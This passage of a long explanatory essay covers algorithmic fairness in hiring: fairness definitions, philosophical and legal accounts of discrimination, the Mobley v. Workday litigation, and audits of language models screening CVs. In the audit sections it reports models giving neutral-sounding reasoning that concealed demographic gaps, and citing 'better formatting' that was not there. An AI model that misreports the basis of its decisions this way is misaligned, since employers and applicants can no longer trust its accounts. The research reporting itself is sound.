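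This error does not affect demographic parity, which is a good reason to use it where the records are doubtful. Correcting the records may be better still, because equal selection rates would not help the site find the 20 people it overlooked. Even correct records are not enough if past injustice explains why fewer people in group B are qualified. Kusner and colleagues argue that an employer in that position should predict only the part of the outcome that group membership did not cause.

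### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that nearly all the group definitions fail as requirements of fairness. He imagines people who are each randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. A program uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The program does not use the room assignments, and no program could predict the flips better. It seems to treat everyone perfectly fairly.

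Now suppose that the coins fall exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads correctly predicted | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
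| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The program violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. (Under Kleinberg and colleagues' exception, some program can meet their conditions when base rates are equal, but the most accurate one may not.) Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the program meets only calibration within groups. It violates the others because room B happens to contain more people whose coins are close to 0.5, which nobody can predict well.

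Hedden's conclusion applies to predictions, not to the decisions people base on them. He accepts that breaking one of these criteria can be evidence of unfairness. He also doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, because fairness may require a program to ignore group membership and its proxies.

Several philosophers have replied that hiring and sentencing are too unlike coin flips for the example to matter. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises one such reply, written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden had already conceded that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't affect how anyone behaves. He answers that one fair program that breaks a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. His logic is correct, but an example about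 coins can't refute the narrower view, which an employer could hold, that equal opportunity is necessary between groups with a history of unjust treatment.

The reason for the errors also matters. In Hedden's example, the people in room B are hard to predict because of bad luck, and the labels already contain all the information anyone could have. A hiring program, by contrast, may be worse at recognising qualified people in group B because its developers collected information that suits group A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two relevant arguments. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict success, so those who would succeed have trouble showing it. Lazar and Stone consider a program unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably harming its accuracy for others. No such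 improvement is possible for the coins, so on their account Hedden's program can be fair while a hiring program with the same error rates is not. This seems the best reply to Hedden because it accepts his verdict about the coins and explains why that verdict may not apply to other cases.

Others question whether calibration deserves special status. Hu argues that a program calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will not be calibrated for every other group those people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. A score can therefore mean the same thing for women as for men but something different for women over 50.

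In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) tries to preserve both equalised odds and predictive parity by applying them to matched pairs of people who differ in group membership but are alike in other relevant respects. If each applicant from group B is matched with an applicant from group A who has the same training and experience, the base rates should be roughly equal, and the two criteria no longer have to conflict under Chouldechova's equation. But it is hard to decide which traits to match. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that traits such as studying mathematics are partly what society means by being male. If so, matching women with men who took the same degree removes some of the difference that an investigator wanted to examine.

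### What could make a choice wrong

If bias is relative to a chosen definition, an employer might seem able to make a program unbiased by picking a definition it already meets. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for a staffing company, applied nine measures to a program that ranks candidates and found that different families of measures could give conflicting results for the same change to a CV. An employer who waited for such results before choosing a definition could publish the flattering ones. Choosing before the test prevents this, but an employer who knows its own program can still make a self-serving choice in advance.

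People choose which fairness definition to care about, but only counting determines whether the program in the example meets equalised odds. People can also choose a definition badly. For example, an employer who relies on equal opportunity when the references are skewed makes a factual mistake that better references would reveal.

A choice of fairness definition can also be wrong because it serves only the person who made it. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most fairness definitions encode the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and in effect treat bias as a failure to maximise profit. Predictive parity fits this description fairly well, since employers want every recommendation to be equally reliable. Kasy would rather study how automated decisions change people's welfare between and within groups. For the hiring program, that might mean comparing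 what members of group B would earn with and without it, a comparison that none of the formulas above includes.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that could guide the choice of definition. They hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects, whatever their race, sex or other morally arbitrary traits. If being qualified is what justifies interviewing one applicant and not another, the principle requires equal chances among the qualified and equal chances among the unqualified, which is equalised odds. If a city has a few summer jobs that anyone can do, nothing about the applicants justifies preferring some of them, so everyone should have the same chance, and the principle leads to demographic parity. People can still disagree about what justifies an interview, but that is a moral disagreement, which choosing a fairness definition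 doesn't settle.

Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, doubt that fairness formulas can capture justice at all, because many social goals can't be naturally expressed in terms of predictions. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and notes that the effect of a score depends on how people use it. A high false positive rate burdens a group when a positive prediction means jail, but may benefit the group when it means an interview or a free training course.

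An employer that dislikes its program's results doesn't have to change the program. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge, which is hardest on the poor. A government could exempt poor drivers, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. In the hiring example, a training scheme might raise the number of qualified people in group B from 30 to 60. The unchanged program would then recommend 52 people from each group, 48 of them qualified, and would meet all four group definitions.

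## When unequal treatment is wrongful discrimination

Every hiring program treats applicants unequally, because its purpose is to recommend some of them and not others. Choosing a fairness definition doesn't settle which of these differences in treatment are wrongful. Two people can agree that a program favours men and still disagree about whether it wrongfully discriminates against women.

Lindloff and Siegert propose that distinguishing people becomes discrimination when it relies on characteristics irrelevant to the task. They give the example of a program that separates apples from cucumbers by colour and shape. Using those features is acceptable because they are relevant to telling the two apart, though they would work badly for apples and oranges. Hiring should generally depend on qualifications, so a hiring program that favours applicants of one sex relies on an irrelevant characteristic.

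Lindloff and Siegert also use the test to criticise equal treatment. Suppose a program designs a school curriculum using data on every child in the world, so that no group is over- or underrepresented. It then prescribes the same lessons at the same speed for everyone, including a physically disabled boy and a girl who is selectively mute. They think the program's real fault is discrimination, because it ignores differences that matter for learning, though they expect most people to call it biased. Similarly, employers in the United States and the European Union must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, so giving every applicant the same test can be unlawful.

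Which characteristics are relevant depends on the job. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bias and Discrimination in AI* that a program that favours young applicants discriminates only if the context doesn't justify hiring more young people than old. A film company casting the part of a twelve-year-old has a good reason to prefer young applicants, but an accountancy firm probably doesn't, even if both hire the same ratio of young to old people.

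### When sex predicts performance

The relevance test is harder to apply when a protected attribute carries information. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London imagine that gender correlates with some trait T that helps to predict job performance. An employer could use T without moral objection, but it is hard to measure. Danks and London ask whether the employer may use gender instead, but don't claim to have an answer.

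Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men have T, and that 80% of people with T do the job well, compared with 50% of people without it. If the employer knows only an applicant's sex, a woman has a 68% chance of doing the job well (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), and a man has a 62% chance. A program that can't observe T will make better predictions on average if it ranks women above men with the same CV. But it will also rank a woman without T above a man with T, even though her real chance is 50% and his is 80%.

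Lindloff and Siegert describe the bad kind of bias as unfair treatment based on "outcome-irrelevant characteristics", and give gender in hiring as an example. In this case gender is relevant to the outcome, at least statistically, so their test seems to permit what they meant it to forbid. They could reply that gender matters only as evidence of T, since it would add nothing if the employer could measure T directly. But the same is true of much of a CV. Employers value a degree, for example, mainly as evidence of ability. Lindloff and Siegert still need a reason to treat a person's sex as worse evidence than a degree.

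The employer can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring T, for example with a one-day paid trial. If it can't, someone has to explain what would be wrong with using gender.

### Demeaning, harmful or disrespectful

Philosophers have offered several accounts of what makes discrimination wrong, and AI systems are a difficult case for them because a program has no intentions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes a hypothetical that the judge put to lawyers for Workday, a company that sells hiring software. In it, a vendor's tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers who use the tool do not. We can change the example so that the vendor doesn't know either, because the program picked up the rule from past hiring decisions.

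Deborah Hellman holds that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, that is, when someone with some power over them treats them as having lower moral worth. A head teacher can seat pupils in the hall by surname without demeaning anyone. Seating Black pupils on the left and white pupils on the right is demeaning, even if the seats are equally good, because of what racial separation has meant historically. The head teacher's intentions don't determine whether the seating is demeaning. An employer could therefore demean Black applicants by using software that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, even if the employer doesn't know the software does this.

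A rule that nobody knows about is a problem for this account, because it is unclear how such a rule could express anything. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, faces a similar difficulty with a broader theory and accepts that secret algorithmic discrimination may in limited cases be morally neutral. Hellman could reply that an insult is still an insult when the listener doesn't speak the language. But the speaker in that case understands the insult, whereas in the changed example nobody knows about the rule.

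Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong, when it is, because it harms people, leaving them worse off than they should have been. This is the easiest account to apply to a program. The graduates lose interviews regardless of what anyone knew or intended, so one can object to the rule without blaming a person. The account does less well when discrimination insults someone without harming him. Suppose a racist manager turns down a Black applicant, who gets a better job the next day as a result. The applicant is better off, but most people would say the manager wronged him.

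Benjamin Eidelson thinks some discrimination is wrong in itself, because it disrespects people, and some is wrong only because of its consequences. A decision-maker disrespects people by giving too little weight to their interests, or to their standing as individuals who make their own choices. A program has no attitude towards applicants' standing, so it can't disrespect them in this sense. A vendor who knows that the program uses a discriminatory rule and sells it anyway clearly can, and so perhaps can an employer who has reason to suspect the program and never checks it. If nobody knew about the rule or had reason to suspect it, the discrimination is wrong only because of its consequences. Sahlgren, who applies a slightly modified version of Eidelson's theory to algorithms, includes direct harm, the demeaning message and the reinforcement of stigma among these consequences.

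Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen both give special importance to *socially salient* groups, meaning groups whose membership affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Programs can also disadvantage groups that nobody has a name for. Ferrer and colleagues cite a worry that data-driven systems produce arbitrary categories instead of real communities. If a program marked down everyone who applied on a Tuesday, those applicants could complain that this was arbitrary. Sahlgren suggests that such a case may not be objectionable in the way gender discrimination is, because applying on a Tuesday has no wider social significance.

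These accounts also give different reasons for and against using gender to stand in for T. On the harm account, it matters who loses and how badly off they already are, so ranking women lower in a trade that has long excluded them would probably be worse than ranking men lower in it. For Hellman, it matters whether the ranking treats one sex as inferior. Eidelson's account suggests a third objection, that the employer is judging a man by what other men are like. This objection is strong if the employer ignores what the man himself has done, but weaker if the employer has considered his whole record and gender changes the result only slightly.

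### The legal tests

Courts have faced a version of Danks and London's puzzle. The Workday order discusses *Spirt*, a 1982 case in which an appeals court held a retirement benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that systematically led to higher payments for men. Nobody can know in advance how long a particular woman will live, so the tables used her sex as a stand-in. Four years earlier, in *Manhart*, the US Supreme Court had ruled against an employer that required women to pay more into a pension because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true of women as a group, but the law protects individuals. In 2011 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against charging men and women different insurance premiums.

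Emory and Grossman explain that American courts recognise two main forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally disadvantaging people because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but has discriminatory effects. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but it treats intent differently.

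| Test | What the applicant has to show | Intent required? | How the employer can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | The employer treated them worse because of a protected attribute | Yes | It had another reason or, rarely, the job genuinely requires the attribute |
| Disparate impact (US) | A particular practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group | No | The practice is job-related and a business necessity |
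| Direct discrimination (EU) | They got less favourable treatment on a protected ground | No | A narrow exception applies |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral rule puts their group at a particular disadvantage | No | The rule has a legitimate aim, and is an appropriate and necessary means to it |

Intent does not have to involve hostility. An employer who knowingly prefers women because more of them have T treats men worse because of their sex, and that is disparate treatment even if the employer likes men. (European law is more permissive about age, where a direct preference can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.)

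Disparate impact is the theory that lawyers typically apply to automated decisions, according to Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, a claim goes through up to three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a practice and shows that it produces a disparity.
2. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
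3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

For the first step, people often use the *four-fifths rule*, which dates from 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is initial evidence of adverse impact. The recruitment site in the earlier example would fail because it recommended 52 applicants from group A and 31 from group B, a ratio of 0.60.

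Ferrer and colleagues also describe the *Castaneda rule*, under which the number of people selected from a protected group should be no more than three standard deviations below the number expected from random selection. If the site chose its 83 people at random from two groups of equal size, it would choose an average of 41.5 from group B, with a standard deviation of √(83 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.6. The actual figure of 31 is 2.3 standard deviations below that average, so the site would pass this test.

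The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a much larger site has 100,000 applicants in each group and recommends 50% of group A and 48% of group B. It passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.96. But group B receives 1,000 fewer recommendations than expected under random selection, a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. So a small employer can fail the four-fifths rule by chance, and a very large one can pass it despite a disparity that is almost certainly not due to chance. Ferrer and colleagues report that the European Union has set no strict threshold.

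A disparity alone does not show wrongful discrimination. At the second step, the smaller site could point out that it recommends 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, and that group A has more of them. This would be a good defence if the site's records of who is qualified are sound, but not if they come from skewed references. Yu and colleagues describe the underlying legal question as whether the disparity is caused by job-relevant qualifications or by proxies such as names and addresses.

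The program that learned to reject graduates of historically Black colleges would be difficult to challenge as disparate treatment, since nobody intended the rule. A disparate impact claim would not require proof of intent. In this respect, disparate impact law is closer to Lippert-Rasmussen's account, while disparate treatment law is closer to the part of Eidelson's account that concerns disrespect.

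### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday is the most closely watched American test of these ideas. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools and has gotten none of them. According to his complaint, one company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no person had read his application.

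In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that discrimination law covers employers but not software vendors. The statutes also cover "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes an automated agent from a human one. She used her example about the historically Black colleges to argue that, if vendors were exempt, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination, because the employers lacked the intent and the law wouldn't cover the vendor that had it.

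The same order dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims go forward, as Labor and Employment Law Insights (2024) reports, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday wanted to exclude Black, older or disabled people. But two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Lin ruled that applicants can bring them too, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

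In an order of 22 June 2026, Lin let a claim about proxies proceed. Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, alleges that Workday's tools discriminated against her because of her asthma and past cancer. She says hiring tools can pick up "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery" (quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for people who live and applied for work elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim on procedural grounds. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

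Workday denies wrongdoing. It told HR Dive that customers keep full control of their hiring and that its technology considers only job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That last claim would be a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but it doesn't answer Hughes. A tool that never sees a medical record can still mark down a CV for an eight-month gap that the applicant spent in cancer treatment.

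The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. Workday asked Lin not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in their position, which it says could mean millions of applicants. It also asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and whom she provisionally allowed to sue together in May 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

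- The plaintiffs challenge three features, which two different companies built and which each customer switches on and configures for itself.
- For the great majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI features scored or screened them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it.
- Applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

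The missing age data is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, since nobody can calculate selection rates by age without knowing applicants' ages. The comparison of employers is much weaker. People who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, so their experiences would look alike whether or not the software discriminated. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including those hired. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

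### American policy on disparate impact

Mobley can rely on disparate impact because he is a private plaintiff, but the federal government now opposes the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those containing the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. It prefers a reading in which disparate impact is a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination" and an employer is liable only when the disparity strongly suggests intent. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026)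 notes that the opinion focuses on race.

The government's main complaint in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* is that the guidelines pushed employers into racial discrimination. An employer who fears liability for unequal results may start choosing people by race to even them out. This is a real risk, since the recruitment site could avoid failing the four-fifths rule by recommending 11 more people from group B, whatever their qualifications. The business necessity defence is supposed to remove the need for this, but proving necessity is expensive, and an employer might find it cheaper to choose people by race.

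However, the government's reading has a serious drawback when applied to AI systems. A strong pattern in a human manager's decisions may well be evidence of the manager's intent, but a program may learn a pattern without its developers' knowledge, so the pattern is poor evidence of their intent. If disparate impact counted only as evidence of intent, the learned rule against historically Black colleges would probably be lawful until somebody discovered it and kept using it.

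The opinion does not change Title VII. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the statute's disparate impact provisions remain in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce them. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, which would also remove a safe harbour for employers who have properly validated their tests. Employers might therefore lose some protection and still face private lawsuits. Former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026).

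Several states have taken the opposite approach. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected attributes. A 2024 Colorado law, which the legislature later postponed, defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Like Lin's ruling on agents, the Connecticut rule prevents a company from escaping responsibility by handing a decision to software.

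New York City relies on disclosure. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates, or rates of high scores, by sex and by race and ethnicity, and compares them as the four-fifths rule does. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require figures for age or disability, so an audit might not cover the complaints of Hughes or the 15,000 older applicants. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, and reports that the state comptroller audited the law's enforcement in December 2025.

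### Hiring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), this means they face conformity assessments, which check a system against the Act's requirements, and continued monitoring. Developers must also examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

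The AI Act leaves the definition of discrimination to older laws, such as the 2000 directive on racial and ethnic origin, which apply to employers whatever tools they use. A company could therefore complete every assessment the Act requires and still lose an indirect discrimination case if its program put one ethnic group at a disadvantage that the company couldn't justify.

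## What audits of hiring models show

Much of the evidence on how hiring programs treat applicants comes from paired audits, which economists developed to study human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues give the gap in that experiment as 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names, after adjusting for employer and occupation. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, give it as 2.1 points, probably without the adjustment.

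### A reversal between model generations

Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

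The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points for human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those gaps are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for gender, available for 13 of the models, follow a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten later models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. The table shows five of the models.

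| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Black-white pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men | 1,396 (5.8%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.80 towards women | 2,282 (9.5%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 towards Black names | 1.85 towards women | 908 (3.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 towards Black names | 0.84 towards women | 3,643 (15.2%) |
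| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant | 1,775 (7.4%) |

Under the test's symmetry standard, equally qualified groups should get "yes" equally often. Gao and colleagues apply it to gaps in either direction and consider neither desirable. Demographic parity and equal opportunity conflict when one group has more qualified applicants, but they need not conflict here because both groups have the same CVs.

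The last column of the table suggests a stricter standard, that each pair of identical applicants should get the same answer. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Its average gap is almost zero because the Black applicant got the only "yes" in 904 of those pairs and the white applicant in 871. Some of the differences may be random, since the test's settings reduce variation between runs but may not eliminate it. In the rest, a name would have decided the outcome, and an applicant who lost an interview that way is no better off because someone else lost one for the opposite reason.

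How much a gap matters also depends on how many applicants a model accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so those with white names were only about 2% more likely to be accepted, but those with Black names were roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected. None of the race gaps would fail the four-fifths rule. One of the gender gaps would, because Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 22% of the men and 28% of the women, a ratio of 0.79.

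Only one of the models dates from 2023, which weakens the evidence for a reversal. The models also gave one-word answers, the GPT-5 models had their reasoning switched off, and all the jobs were entry-level. An employer's own system would probably give a model more information about the company and the job.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details to a hiring test can bring out bias that a simpler test misses. In simple tests, several models that had been instructed to avoid bias showed almost none. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates appeared despite the same instructions. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white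 ones and women over men. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the gap.

Karvonen and Marks also assume that race and sex should make no difference, and their remedy enforces this directly. They find the patterns in a model's internal activity that distinguish the groups, and set those patterns to the midpoint between the groups for every applicant. This brought all the gaps below 2.5 points.

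The newest models may have smaller gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They used 12 profiles per field, gave each one 40 names, and had the models rate candidates, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. Shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points. But the prompts were minimal, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked unbiased with minimal prompts, so the result may not hold in a realistic hiring system.

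### Interviews, salaries and lists

The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model has to decide. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 public CVs and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini, in the recruiter role, estimated $899 a year more for the male version, but Gao and colleagues found that the same model favours women for interviews.

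The two results are compatible, because Keita and colleagues changed the wording of the CVs as well as the names. In their example, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen, with the same work history, is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". To separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, they used 300 of the CVs to combine male names with the wording from the female versions and vice versa. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role.

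For GPT-4o-mini, the name made no significant difference, so the wording seems to explain its salary gap. But for a DeepSeek model in the recruiter role, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the salary by about 1.5%. The DeepSeek version in Gao and colleagues' test favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. An employer who used one model to choose interviewees and set salaries might therefore interview more women and offer them less.

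Keita and colleagues use "bias" in a nearly neutral sense. They compare the outputs with a baseline in which all twelve versions get similar answers, but say that a departure from it isn't necessarily unfair. That seems right when the versions differ in wording, since a technical lead may earn more than a people manager. But if people tend to describe women's work in the terms associated with lower pay, the wording acts as a proxy for sex.

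A symmetry standard also covers tendencies unrelated to social groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked four candidates, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places. This estimate is about twice the largest estimated demographic effect on the rankings, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is larger. An employer who listed candidates alphabetically could therefore disadvantage some ethnic groups, as the Toronto school boards did with their online classes.

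### Whether the model picks the better candidate

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose the better candidate, because a program that tossed a coin for every applicant would show no gap between groups but would be useless for hiring. From 186 job descriptions, they generated CVs that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one to three of these qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three that the employer preferred but did not require. They therefore knew which candidate in each pair was better without relying on past hiring decisions, which might be biased.

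When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified one about 90% of the time and GPT-5 about 87%. When they differed by three, both models did so about 99% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B chose the better-qualified candidate in only 47% of cases with one difference, mostly because it declined to choose.

Castleman and colleagues then gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates whose CVs signalled different races and genders. A valid screener should choose neither, but most models picked one in more than 10% of pairs. Some cited "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. When the models had to choose, they picked white men least often overall, though GPT-5 showed only negligible differences between groups.

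The study combines two standards, that relevant qualifications should affect the decision and that irrelevant traits should not. A model can meet one without meeting the other. When one candidate was better qualified, the models wrongly favoured weaker candidates at similar rates whatever their race or gender. The preference for women and Black candidates therefore seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker. These results support only part of what Castleman and colleagues suggest, which is that training against bias may have gone too far, so that demographic signals override qualifications. A tie-breaker could still affect many people, since a popular job may attract hundreds of applicants with nearly equal CVs.

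### Separating qualifications from names

Real groups of applicants often differ in education and experience as well as in names. A paired audit removes the differences in education and experience, while a simple comparison of selection rates combines their effects with any effect of the names. Yu and colleagues try to separate the two. They used American population statistics to generate 60,884 CVs for five occupations, so that education, experience, home state and names vary with sex, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. Language models then scored each CV from 0 to 100 for suitability for the job.

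The main analysis compares men and women and splits the difference in their average scores into three parts:

- The *qualifications path* is how much women's average score would change if they had men's education and years of experience.
- The *proxy path* is how much it would change if they had men's names and home states.
- The *direct effect* is whatever difference remains.

The size of the effect through each path can depend on which change comes first, so Yu and colleagues average the results from both orders. They treat the qualifications path as potentially lawful, by analogy with business necessity, and the proxy path as unlawful. Their test therefore assumes a causal definition of fairness, under which a difference is a bias if it arises through an illegitimate path.

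They ran 120 tests, covering both race and gender, and describe five patterns. By their definitions, one test can fit more than one pattern.

| Pattern | How often | What the overall gap would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the CV doesn't state race or sex | 49 of 80 tests | Leaving out race and sex didn't prevent their influence |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 | The model appears to treat the groups alike |
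| An effect only through qualifications | 6 of 120 | The gap may be legally defensible |
| An effect only through names and addresses | 6 of 120 | The gap has no job-related explanation |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 | The two may reinforce or offset each other |

Suppose men's longer experience adds three points to their average score, and a direct preference for women subtracts three. Men's and women's averages would be equal, and an auditor who compared only the averages would miss the preference. When the researchers attached a profile photo to the CV, the direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons.

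The direct effects are harder to interpret than they look in the table. If a woman's CV doesn't state her sex, the model has to infer it from other information, most obviously her first name, and the effect of that information should be counted in the proxy path. But Yu and colleagues merged some detailed categories into broader ones to make their estimates more stable. If they did this with names, part of the effect of names could have been counted as a direct effect.

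The researchers acknowledge that their division into legitimate and illegitimate routes is also open to dispute. They count years of experience as a qualification, so if a model put carers at a disadvantage by giving far too much weight to unbroken employment, their method would classify the resulting gap as potentially defensible.

### Averages and thresholds

An auditor who finds a gap still has to decide how large it must be to count as bias. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, show how much this threshold matters. They re-analysed a 2024 study in which Wilson and Caliskan used three language models to rank equally qualified candidates for real jobs. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. The models compared the embeddings of CVs and job descriptions, so the reversal that Gao and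 colleagues found in models that answer questions may not extend to models that search through CVs.

Those percentages don't show how large the advantages were. For one model, Wilson and colleagues compared the selection rates of Black and white men among the top 50 candidates, dividing the lower rate by the higher. The average ratio was 0.763, but the ratios for individual rankings varied from 0.042 to 1. Under the four-fifths rule, 55% of the rankings were discriminatory. Under a two-thirds threshold, which they derive from a test of statistical significance, 21% were.

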